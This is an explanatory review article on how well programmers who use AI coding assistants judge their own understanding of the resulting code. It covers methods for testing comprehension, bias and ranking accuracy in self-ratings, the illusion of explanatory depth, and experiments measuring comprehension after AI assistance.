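# Self-reported and actual understanding of code written with an AI assistant

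## What it means to judge one's own understanding of code well

Programmers who build software with an AI assistant can end up responsible for code they did not write. Some use a chatbot, which answers in text and leaves them to copy or adapt the code, while others use a coding agent, which edits their files itself. In both cases, someone will later have to correct the code, extend it or answer for it, and how well that goes depends partly on how well they understand it. Researchers can ask programmers to rate their own understanding, usually from 1 to 5, or give them a test. The rating is self-reported understanding, and the test score is measured understanding. Whether the two agree is a question about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which psychologists have long studied with word lists and textbook passages. For code written with AI, most of the direct evidence dates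 from 2026.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a feature to an online shop. The feature works, all the automated tests pass, and she rates her understanding of the new code 5 out of 5 on a questionnaire. What would show that her rating is accurate?

Passing tests don't show how well a programmer understands the code, because the code would pass them whoever had typed the prompt. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), an experiment in which programmers worked on an existing codebase with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, one participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. This participant was not overconfident, and reported that Copilot had helped with understanding "just a little bit, not much". *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between task success and understanding among 54 students who each built a small browser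 game. Students' background skill and the AI tool they used together explained 40% of the variation in comprehension scores, and adding how completely each game met its requirements raised this to only 42%.

### Confidence in what?

Her 5 may also answer a different question from the one on the form. A programmer who feels confident about some code may mean that she understands it, that it does what she intended, or that it is correct, which for many programs includes being secure. A very short function is enough to pull these apart. Suppose the shop's rule is that a discount takes a percentage off the price and that no price may fall below zero, and an AI tool writes this:

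```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent / 100
```

A programmer reads a function that takes a percentage off a price, and she can state its result for any input. It does not do what she intended, because she wanted to take off a fixed sum. It is also incorrect, because a discount of 150% would make the price negative. She knows about both problems because she understands the function completely.

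A second programmer never reads the discount function. He wants 10% off, tries it on a price of 200, gets 180 and moves on. The function does what he intended, but he could not say what it does at 150%, where it breaks the shop's rule. If customers can enter the percentage in a web form, he has also created a security hole.

Suppose the tool now adds a line that keeps the percentage between 0 and 100, and the function is correct. A third programmer misread the rule as a fixed amount off and cannot follow the new line. Her code is correct, but she does not understand it, and it does not do what she meant it to do.

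Evidence about one of these kinds of confidence therefore does not carry over to another. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must hold true when a piece of code runs. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. These were judgments of correctness, and a programmer could follow every line of a function and still misjudge a claim about it. A good questionnaire measures these things separately. Balepur and colleagues, for example, used separate items to ask their students whether they understood how their code worked, whether they could easily extend it, and whether it felt like their own, which is also distinct from understanding it.

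### How researchers test understanding

To check how well people rate their own understanding of code, researchers need a measure of understanding, and they have never agreed on one. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, mapped 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and found no established definition of understanding that the experimenters relied on. Studies often measured whatever their method happened to capture, such as the number of correct answers about a function or the time taken to find a bug. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, compares such experiments to a game of challenge and response. The subject claims to understand some code, the experimenter sets a task as proof, and the task in effect defines understanding. The same self-rating can therefore be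 accurate by one test and inaccurate by another.

In a recall test, people answer questions about what is in the code without looking at it. Balepur and colleagues gave each student lists of functions and page elements and asked which of them existed in the student's own files. They also showed pairs of snippets that did the same job and asked which one was the student's. The idea comes from research on chess, where experts easily memorise meaningful positions but not random arrangements of pieces. Feitelson cites an early programming experiment in which people who recalled code better were also better at modifying it. But he notes that programmers rarely do anything like this at work, and that people may fail to recall code because it is unconventional rather than hard. People who use AI tools may also fail to remember a function's name because they never typed it, yet understand the function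 as soon as they see it again.

Asking what a piece of code is for comes closer to the everyday sense of understanding, but descriptive names and comments can reveal the answer to someone who has not read the code itself. Free-text answers also need grading, and graders don't always agree. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had two people grade every summary participants wrote. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

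Other questions test whether the programmer can predict the code's behaviour, such as what it returns for a given input or what would happen if someone changed it. Balepur and colleagues asked students what would happen if the label of the game's status line were changed only in the page's HTML. The right answer was that the status would never update. Answering requires knowing how two parts of the program connect, but a student with a good general knowledge of web programming can work much of that out from the snippet on the screen. Of the four types of question in the study, this type was the only one on which students who had used an agent did about as well as those who had used a chatbot. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still knew how the website behaved without knowing its code. Feitelson points out that a person who can see the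 code can predict its output by executing it one instruction at a time, as a machine would, without ever forming an idea of what the whole is for.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested understanding by asking participants to find errors in programs. They made small changes to working programs that left them running but made them wrong: a number off by one, a condition turned into its opposite, a plus changed to a minus. The task is simple to mark and stays the same whether a person wrote the code, generated it or has never seen it. Feitelson cautions that a reader can spot some bugs, such as syntax errors, by scanning the surface, so only errors of meaning count as evidence of understanding. He also distinguishes wrong elements, which are visible in the code, from missing ones, which a reader notices only with a prior idea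 of what the code should do. Changes like those Oertel and colleagues made are mostly of the visible kind. When people check their own code, the task also partly tests memory, since participants said they had found more than half of the errors in their self-written programs by remembering the original.

Extending the code looks most like real work, but people can do it while understanding only the part they need to change. Feitelson regards this strategy as a serious threat to such experiments. The result also depends on the code a person starts with. In Balepur and colleagues' data, students' comprehension scores and the completeness of their first version each predicted how well they extended it, so a good starting version can make up for weak understanding.

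The conditions of a quiz affect what it measures. Balepur and colleagues hid the students' code, except for the snippets in the questions. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) kept the code visible during four multiple-choice questions on maintenance, summary, mental execution and structure, but set a limit of two to three minutes to stop participants from putting off their reading until the quiz. A low score may therefore reflect forgetting when the code is hidden, or slow reading when time is limited.

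As late as 2020, it was an open question how far such measures agree. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) drew on ten earlier studies, of which nine reported time, six correctness and four subjective ratings. It noted that nobody knew whether these measures correlate or whether all of them are good proxies for comprehension.

Arvan and colleagues had five experienced software engineers rank eight short Java methods by how hard they were to understand. The engineers first worked alone, then read one another's anonymous reasons, then debated their remaining differences in an online forum. By the end, all five agreed on the order of 21 of the 28 possible pairs. The researchers also had 44 students work through the same methods, and compared 14 measures of difficulty from that work with the experts' ranking. On a scale from −1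 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), the time students took to predict an output agreed best with the ranking, at 0.86. The time they took to write a summary reached 0.71. Students' ratings of difficulty agreed less closely, at 0.64 for the task and 0.50 for the code. Accuracy on questions about syntax, such as whether a name occurs in a condition, scored −0.37, which suggests that those questions measure something else.

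With only eight methods, just the five highest correlations were statistically significant. A more important limit for judging self-ratings is that the experts ranked code, not people. A long average time on an output question probably means the code is hard, but one student may take long simply because she is careful. The study also leaves out debugging and extending code. It gives good reason to distrust syntax questions and prefer questions about behaviour, but it cannot show which test best identifies programmers who understand their own code.

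The older literature would be more useful here if it had tested people on their own code, but Oertel and colleagues found no such test among Wyrich and colleagues' 95 experiments. Teachers of programming have long questioned students about the programs they hand in, and a few researchers have studied developers' memory of systems they worked on, but the main experimental tradition used code written by somebody else. Balepur and colleagues suspect that researchers assumed writing code brings understanding. Self-ratings were also rare. Arvan and colleagues counted studies up to March 2026 and found 37 that had participants answer comprehension questions and two that had them rate their own understanding of code.

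Testing understanding is also difficult in practice because nobody can write questions about a participant's program until the participant has finished it. Balepur and colleagues had a language model fill question templates with pieces of each student's code, while in Oertel and colleagues' experiment the experimenter planted the errors by hand. Both methods work, but no two people take exactly the same test, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the questions. Balepur and colleagues compared samples of questions from their two groups and saw no clear difference in difficulty.

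### Bias, ranking accuracy and stability

Even with a sound test, a programmer's rating can agree with the test in one respect and not in another. The figures in this table are invented. Five programmers each predict their score on a test of their own code, then take the test. The two columns of predictions show two ways the same five people might have judged themselves.

| Programmer | Actual score | Inflated predictions | Reversed predictions |
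|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 57 | 76 | 57 |
| Bias | | +19 | 0 |
| Correlation with score | | 0.98 | −0.72 |

Bias is the average predicted score minus the average actual score, so a positive value means overconfidence. The inflated predictions average 76 and the actual scores average 57, which gives a bias of +19. Ranking accuracy is the extent to which people who rate themselves higher also score higher. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, where 1 means that self-ratings and scores rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one falls as the other rises. For the inflated predictions it is about 0.98. A manager could therefore use these predictions to find the person who best understands the code, but would be wrong to expect A to score 90.

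The reversed predictions have no bias, but they are useless for choosing anybody, since E expects the highest score and gets the lowest.

Calibration means agreement between stated confidence and actual performance on the same scale. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) gives the standard example of a well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments and is right about 70% of the time. A nonzero bias shows a calibration gap in the group, but members of a group with zero bias may still be poorly calibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reversed predictions miss by 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30 points, an average of 16, which is not much better than the inflated predictions' average miss of 19.

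The same split can occur within one person's answers. *Calibration Research* describes a student who expects 85% on a test and gets 85%, but who felt sure of the items she got wrong and doubtful about the ones she got right. According to the article, research on judgments of text comprehension has found little or no relation between accuracy about the overall score and accuracy about individual items, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

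Psychologists usually calculate ranking accuracy within a person. Each reader rates several texts, and the correlation between ratings and scores shows whether the reader understood the higher-rated texts better. This correlation tends to be low, and *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* puts typical values near 0.25 to 0.27. Experiments on AI-assisted programming often have only one or two programs per person, so their correlations are mainly across people. Greater general skill can raise both a person's ratings and their scores, so a higher correlation for programmers would not by itself mean that they judge their own understanding better than readers do.

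Confidence stability is how closely people's ratings after reflection follow their earlier ones, and measuring it involves no test. The reflection might be a guided review, in which programmers answer questions about their decisions and the code's behaviour. If the five programmers went through such a review and then repeated the reversed predictions exactly, their confidence would be perfectly stable, but E would be as wrong as before. If all five instead lowered the inflated predictions by 19 points, the correlation between the old and new predictions would be a perfect 1, even though everyone had become less confident and the bias had vanished. Reports of stability should therefore give the average change alongside the correlation. Confidence may also drop after people try to explain something, which psychologists link to an illusion of explanatory depth. Without a test score, it is hard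 to tell whether such a drop corrects an inflated rating or makes an accurate one too low.

### Why a rating of 4 is not a prediction of 80%

Few studies of programmers ask them to predict their score. Most ask them to rate their understanding from 1 to 5 and then give them a test scored as a percentage. If the five invented programmers, with their average score of 57, had rated their understanding 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, we couldn't tell whether they were overconfident on average, because a rating doesn't correspond to a particular percentage.

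Whether the programmers seem overconfident depends on how their ratings are converted to percentages. Dividing each rating by 5 gives an average of 72% and a bias of +15 points. Setting 1 to 0% and 5 to 100%, with even steps between, gives 65% and a bias of +8. But the programmers may use a 5 for code on which they would expect to score about 70%, a 4 for about 60%, and so on down. The average is then 56%, and they are slightly underconfident. Nothing in the ratings favours one conversion over another. The result also depends on how hard the experimenter makes the test. Harder questions would make the same 5 look more inflated, even if the programmer understood the code just as well.

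The correlation with the scores is 0.98 under all three conversions because each keeps the ratings in the same order with the same relative spacing. A conversion that kept only the order might change that figure slightly, but it would not change a correlation based on ranks. A 1-to-5 rating can therefore show ranking accuracy but cannot establish overconfidence. For example, Balepur and colleagues rescaled their students' ratings to run from 0 to 1 and found that these rose with the test scores. They concluded that students could generally predict their performance. The result supports that conclusion as a claim about order, but it does not show whether the students as a group rated themselves too high.

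Standardising self-reported and measured understanding, so that each has an average of zero and the same spread, can show that one person is more confident than others with similar results, but not whether the group as a whole is overconfident. Because both averages are set to zero, the average difference between the two measures is also zero, however overconfident the group may be. *Depressive Symptoms are Associated with More Negative Global Metacognitive Biases* standardises veterans' reports of their own cognitive abilities and their results on cognitive tests in this way, and treats the difference as a relative value.

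Ranking accuracy is harder to measure when many ratings are at the top of the scale. Of the 33 programmers whose ratings Oertel and colleagues analysed, 24 gave their self-written code a 5, so there are no differences among those 24 ratings for a correlation to measure.

The remedy is to ask for the judgment in the units of the test. In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (2025), readers' predictions and test scores both ran from 0 to 5, so the researchers could calculate bias as well as ranking accuracy. A programmer could likewise predict how many of twelve questions about her code she will answer correctly. Some doubt remains even then. Higham, Zawadzka and Hanczakowski (2016) argue in *Internal Mapping and Its Impact on Measures of Absolute and Relative Metacognitive Accuracy* that people first have to turn a feeling of knowing into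 a number, and that the usual comparison of average ratings with average performance does not account for this step. Two programmers who feel they understand their code equally well might therefore predict different scores, such as 8 and 10.

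## How explaining something changes people's rating of their understanding

People often rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects. A guided review of AI-written code follows much the same order, with programmers rating their confidence, describing the code, and then rating their confidence again.

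*Understanding, fast and shallow* outlines the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) reused this procedure with 83 students and asked for a new rating after each stage. For example, the students explained how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber, then rated their understanding of the pump for the third time.

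Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding lower after explaining something than before. The researchers called this the illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. The overestimate was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as the plots of films. It was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion applied mainly to complicated systems of cause and effect and was not general overconfidence. Later researchers found the illusion in children and in experts.

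A program is a system of that kind, but getting one from an AI tool is more like a procedure. A programmer may therefore judge quite well whether she could get an agent to add a discount to her shop, but much less well whether she understands how the discount changes the price at checkout.

### What the fall in ratings shows

Explaining something is usually thought to lower people's rating of their understanding by exposing gaps in their knowledge of it. If this were the only effect, only the rating of the thing explained should fall. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023) tested this prediction in three preregistered experiments with 831 participants recruited online. Participants rated their understanding of six items from 1 to 7, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed out a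 paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

| Experiment | Ratings of | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | −0.39 |
| 1 | The other five devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | −0.54 |
| 2 | The device explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| 2 | The other five devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | −0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | −0.19 |
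| 3 | The item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | −0.21 |
| 3 | The other five items | 4.01 | 3.59 | −0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | −0.15 |

Participants' ratings of their understanding fell at least as much for the items they had not explained as for the one they had. In the third experiment the six items came from different fields, so a person might explain a zipper and then rate their understanding of how snow forms lower, even though struggling to explain a zipper cannot reveal a gap in their knowledge of snow. Roeder and Nelson had also found that the drop spread to other topics, in an unpublished 2015 manuscript, but they had no control group.

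Ratings fell in the control group too, so explaining accounts for only part of the fall. In the second experiment, copying out a paragraph lowered ratings about half as much as explaining did, a difference of only 0.17 of a point on a 7-point scale. In the third experiment the difference was 0.06. For the items people didn't explain, the difference from the control group was larger, about a quarter of a point in both experiments.

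A second rating can be lower than the first even when nobody has explained anything. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high, or may have had longer to think. Earlier research had also found that people's first answers to questions about themselves tend to be high. The explanation groups were also smaller than the control groups, probably because more people gave up when they had to write an explanation. If those who left were less reflective, the fall in ratings among the rest would be exaggerated. The researchers doubt that this accounts for their results, since the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater.

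They suggest two reasons why the drop in ratings spreads to other topics. People may have many separate illusions of understanding, and failing to explain one topic makes them doubt the rest. Or they may have no special illusion about explanations, only a general overconfidence that any failure reduces. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A further experiment could include procedures, such as how to bake chocolate chip cookies, and test whether those ratings fall too.

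Either way, a drop in someone's rating shows that the first rating was unstable, but not that the second is accurate. In the third experiment, someone who rated her knowledge of snow correctly and then lowered that rating after explaining a zipper badly became less accurate. If most people overrate themselves, lowering ratings in general would still reduce the bias, but lowering everyone's by the same amount would not improve how well the ratings show who understands more.

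The lower rating may not last. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, a student thesis, found that ratings fell again when people repeated the procedure, and by more than the first time.

### Knowing what something does and knowing how it works

Part of the fall in ratings may come from people answering a different question the second time. Someone asked how well she understands a zipper may think of opening and closing one. After trying to explain it, she thinks of the slider and the teeth. Both ratings could be fair answers, the first about what a zipper does and the second about how it works.

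Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether ratings fall after an explanation partly because the first rating question is vague. They told some of their students to base the first rating on the physical and mechanical workings of each device. The fall in ratings was about 0.6 of a standard deviation smaller in this group. It disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. On this evidence, much of the illusion of understanding comes from the vagueness of the first question.

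Results from Meyers and colleagues suggest that a clearer question does not stop people's ratings from falling after they explain a device. In their second experiment, they told participants that understanding a device meant being able to state how each step causes the next, from start to finish. First ratings were lower than in the first experiment, which had used the same six devices without this instruction, but ratings for the device participants explained fell by almost the same amount. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different participants.

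In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices, from staplers to cars, on a 7-point scale, without asking them to explain anything. Half saw pictures of whole devices, and half saw pictures with the parts exposed, such as a car with the bonnet up. Ratings averaged 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, and the whole version was rated higher for 40 of the 41 devices. In a second experiment, 381 students rated devices without seeing pictures. Those who had first answered true-or-false questions about unrelated mechanisms, such as why scars heal, gave an average rating of 4.84, compared with 5.10 for those who had answered questions about what things are for and 5.11 for those who had answered none. The last two averages were similar, so people may think about function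 unless something prompts them to think about mechanism, although the researchers caution against relying on that similarity.

Neither experiment tested what the students knew about the devices, so the lower ratings may be more accurate or only more modest. In the first experiment, students may simply have seen parts they did not recognise and reasonably lowered their ratings.

Seeing a device's parts lowered ratings when the device stayed the same and only the picture changed. Rozenblit and Keil had seemed to find the opposite, since people gave higher first ratings to devices whose parts were mostly visible. They suspected that people mistake seeing the parts for understanding how they work together. But as Zemla and Corral note, devices with visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so a bicycle may get a higher rating than a television because it really is easier to understand.

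Confusing function with mechanism cannot fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The illusion was somewhat smaller for these natural phenomena than for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a broader mistake that covers both cases, in which people assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism.

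Of these causes, the confusion of function with mechanism applies most readily to code, because programmers can run code and see what it does. A programmer who enters a discount and sees the price drop learns what the feature does. If a questionnaire then asks how well she understands the feature, a 5 may be a correct answer about its function. She would be less likely to interpret the question that way if it asked how the code produces the new price.

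The effect of seeing the parts is harder to predict for code. Source code is easier to inspect than the inside of a quartz watch, but reading it does not directly show the order in which the parts run or the values they hold when something goes wrong. Opening the file might lower a programmer's rating of her understanding, as seeing the exposed parts did for Zemla and Corral's students, or raise it if she mistakes recognising the pieces for understanding them. A programmer who never opens the files an agent writes is in the same position as the students who saw only the closed device.

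Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which participants rated their understanding of political policies, then either explained how a policy works or listed reasons for it. Only explaining how it works lowered their ratings. If the same is true of code, asking a programmer why she wanted a percentage discount would not change her confidence, but asking what the function returns for a 150% discount could lower it.

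### Counting outside help as one's own knowledge

The people who explained zippers had to work from memory, but a programmer can open the file or ask the assistant that wrote the code. If she will have both when she next changes the code, she can reasonably count them when she rates how well she could manage. She would be mistaken to believe she could do the same unaided. Psychologists have looked for this mistake among people who use search engines.

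In nine experiments reported in *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had searched the internet for explanations later rated their own ability to explain things more highly than people who had not searched. The effect remained when the researchers matched the two groups on time spent and content read. It also extended to topics that participants had not searched for. Flanagin and Lew (2022) give the example of people who looked up the phases of the moon and then felt better able to answer questions about American history.

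Participants may have assumed they could keep using the internet when they answered, so the researchers also asked how active they expected their brains to be while answering unrelated questions, with more activity representing better explanations. Those who had searched expected more activity. From a further experiment, the researchers concluded that searching did not simply make people more confident in general.

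Later attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, reproduced it across four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching, so the extra confidence did not come from better explanations. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changed people's judgments of their own knowledge. They did replicate a separate finding that searching once makes people more likely to search again.

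Most of these experiments compared one group's ratings with another's, but Adrian Ward's, which the British Psychological Society describes, also included a test. Participants who had used Google on a first quiz predicted higher scores on a second, unaided quiz than participants who had worked alone, but they did no better on it. This is stronger evidence that searching inflated their confidence than a high self-rating would be, because they predicted their scores on the same unaided test they then took.

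Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer extended the argument from search engines to help of any kind in *Harder Than You Think* (2021). They argue that people who get help with a task overestimate how well they would do without it, because the help hides how hard the task is. This is closer to using a coding agent, where the user receives finished work and not just something to read.

If help hides how difficult a task is, people who first try the task alone should judge its difficulty better. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, cite earlier research that supports this and tried delaying help in a data science course. Their 97 graduate students wrote hints for fixing faulty programs, either alone, with an AI-written hint available throughout, or alone first and then with the AI's hint. The students who got help late wrote the best hints and found more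 mistakes than those who never got help, but the three groups did not differ significantly in what they learned. The experiment examined the quality of the students' work rather than how well they judged themselves, so it does not test the claim about overconfidence for code.

Explaining how a zipper works lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, and looking up information about the moon raised them. Self-ratings seem to partly reflect a general sense of competence that depends on how the last task went. After an hour with an agent that got everything right, a programmer may rate her understanding of the code partly by how well the hour went.

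### Ease as a cue

Nobody can inspect their own understanding directly, and testing it thoroughly takes time. Zemla and Corral summarise research suggesting that people instead judge it within seconds from cues such as familiarity and ease of processing. Some of these cues have almost nothing to do with knowledge. People who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video useless for that purpose. Others believed they understood a phenomenon better when told that scientists understood it. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that getting answers more easily from a search engine made people more confident in their own knowledge.

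*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as answers from AI tools become easier to get. It adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source.

For this idea to apply to code, AI help has to make the work feel easier than it is, and people have to take that ease as a sign that they understand. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* is relevant to the first condition. In its study, twenty computer science students each read six pieces of Java, between about 30 and 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask Google's chatbot Gemini any question. They took the four-question quiz on each piece without Gemini, then filled in two standard questionnaires on how demanding and how difficult the task had been.

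To measure effort as it happened, the researchers strapped a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button worn on the thumb as soon as they felt it. Slower presses mean the main task is taking up more attention. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing to Gemini, since typing interferes with pressing the button.

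Students took 11.2% longer to respond on the pieces they read with Gemini. The difference was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. On questionnaires, their ratings of how demanding or difficult the work had felt did not differ significantly. Quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without.

Despite the title, the students reported about the same effort with AI as without it, while the measurements showed more effort with AI. However, 20 people are too few to rule out a small difference in how the work felt. The students also answered the questionnaires after a quiz they always took without Gemini, which may have blurred their memory of the reading.

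The researchers suspect that Gemini left students with a weaker understanding of the code, which made the quiz take more effort. The equal scores do not show whether they are right, because students got every question right on about half of the tasks, leaving little room for a difference to appear. The researchers also acknowledge that higher load can mean deeper engagement.

The study did not test the second step, because it did not have students rate their understanding. Their comments suggest that this step does not happen to everyone. About a quarter relied on Gemini's explanations instead of the code, and one wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code." Another complained that the AI's long explanations took longer to read and caused them to miss vital information they would have found in the code.

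## What programmers can answer about code after AI assistance

To be accurate, a programmer's self-rating has to match what she can answer about her code, so AI assistance should lower her rating only as much as it lowers her understanding. Several experiments have measured how much people can answer about their code after working with an AI tool. These results need a baseline, because people who write their programs themselves don't fully understand them either.

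### Code written by hand

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) questioned adults taking an online introduction to JavaScript in Finland in late 2020, before AI coding assistants were in general use. After handing in a program, students answered two or three questions about it in their own words. In the first exercise, they wrote a function that takes the name of a musical note and its pitch and returns the two together. Of 82 students, 95% could name the function's two parameters, the inputs it expects. Only 67% could say where those inputs' values came from when they tried the function on a test page, and 72% could explain the difference between returning a value and printing it.

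About a third of the students got at least one of these questions wrong, and most of them had working programs. Of the 72 students whose function passed every automated test, 27 gave at least one wrong answer. In a later exercise, students programmed the keys of an on-screen piano, and 42% of the 33 who answered could not say which parts of their program run when the page opens. Some of these students may have understood their code but struggled to explain it, since many students were writing in a second language.

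Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) used software that generated up to three such questions from each student's program. The 291 engineering students were in their second programming course and had written a short Python program that averages rainfall figures. The questions were deliberately simple, yet 27% of the students got at least one wrong. Nearly all (96%) could identify the purpose of a given line, 86% could identify the variable names, and 85% could say which line might send the program into its error-handling block.

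Questions about what happens when a program runs tend to be harder than questions about its text. In *Jask*, Santos, Soares and colleagues (2022) collected 2,274 answers from 123 beginners about their own Java programs. According to Lehtinen and colleagues' 2023 summary, the beginners correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the text but fewer than 50% of those about execution. On average, they reported good confidence for both. This suggests that confidence can fail to match understanding even without AI assistance.

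Some students may have copied code from websites or classmates, so these programs were not necessarily all their own work. Even so, a programmer who writes a program herself, sees it pass its tests and rates her understanding 5 out of 5 will sometimes be wrong.

Working code is even weaker evidence of understanding when students may use AI to write it. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a course that allowed this and then had an automated examiner question each student about their own code for 16 minutes. Students' scores in the dialogue were unrelated to the quality of their submitted code but correlated with their performance across their degree. The course had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show how much AI use reduced students' understanding.

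### Questions about one's own code

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) had each participant do one programming task with AI and another without it. The 69 participants, in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, were 34 bachelor's students, 13 master's students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. One task was to build something new, such as a command-line gift list, and the other was to change existing code, such as by adding a score to a Snake game. The researchers varied which task came first and which one participants did with AI.

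Participants had up to 75 minutes for each task. For the AI task, they had GitHub Copilot in their editor and could use any other AI tool. For the other task, they could still search the web. The researchers kept no detailed log of AI use, so the results can't be attributed to a particular model or used to compare people who delegated everything with people who asked for a little help.

After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the code the participant had just produced. Most sets had six closed questions and three open ones. Participants answered closed questions with a line number, for example the line where the program checks that a number is above a threshold. For an open question, they might have to explain how the program compares two dates and why they chose that approach. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless, which left an average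 of 7.6 per task. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but could not use AI or the web. The researchers graded the answers without knowing whether the participant had used AI.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the median completeness of the work was 35 without AI and 84 with it. But the median share of correct answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it, which is one wrong answer in a set of eight questions.

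Medians can exaggerate a difference when many scores are at the top of the scale, so the researchers also estimated AI's effect on each answer, adjusting for the task, the participant's experience and several other factors. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.58 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.91). At that odds ratio, someone who would answer 90% of the questions correctly without AI would answer about 84% correctly with it. On average, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 11.

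The loss is modest, and people who used AI could still answer most questions about their code. They had also completed much more of the task. A programmer who can answer seven of eight questions about a nearly finished program may know more about the problem than one who can answer all eight about a program that is one-third complete. But people normally rate their understanding of the code that exists, so the AI users should have rated theirs slightly lower.

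The loss may have been greater for open questions (odds ratio 0.45, interval 0.23 to 0.88) than for closed ones (0.61, 0.34 to 1.08). Only the result for open questions is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not show that AI harms the ability to explain code more than the ability to find things in it.

Bachelor's students had nearly the same median score with AI (87%) as without it (88%), but the median for master's students was 67% with AI and 100% without. Twelve of the 13 master's students were assigned to write a set of tests for a movie database. On this task, people with AI averaged 55% on the questions, compared with 93% for people without it. AI also helped most on this task, raising median completeness from 42.5 to 100. Twelve people split between two conditions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result fits the idea that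 people learn least about the work they hand over most fully.

The evidence for experienced programmers is much weaker. Martin-Lopez and colleagues analysed the 22 researchers and professional developers separately and found an odds ratio of 0.55, close to the one for all participants, but its interval ran from 0.17 to 1.79. These data are compatible with a severe loss of understanding, no loss, or a gain.

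Differences in question difficulty are unlikely to explain the overall loss. Two of the researchers rated the difficulty of 100 questions without knowing which condition each came from, and found almost no difference between conditions. Participants switched between files more often when answering questions about code they had written with AI (a median of 44 times, compared with 26 for code written without it). They may have had to look up what they would otherwise have known, though the programs written with AI were also usually longer.

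Martin-Lopez and colleagues call the share of correct answers "code ownership". Their experiment measured whether people could answer questions about code they had finished minutes earlier. It did not measure long-term familiarity with code or responsibility for it, which is what the term usually means in software engineering, or the feeling that something is one's own, which is what ownership means in psychology.

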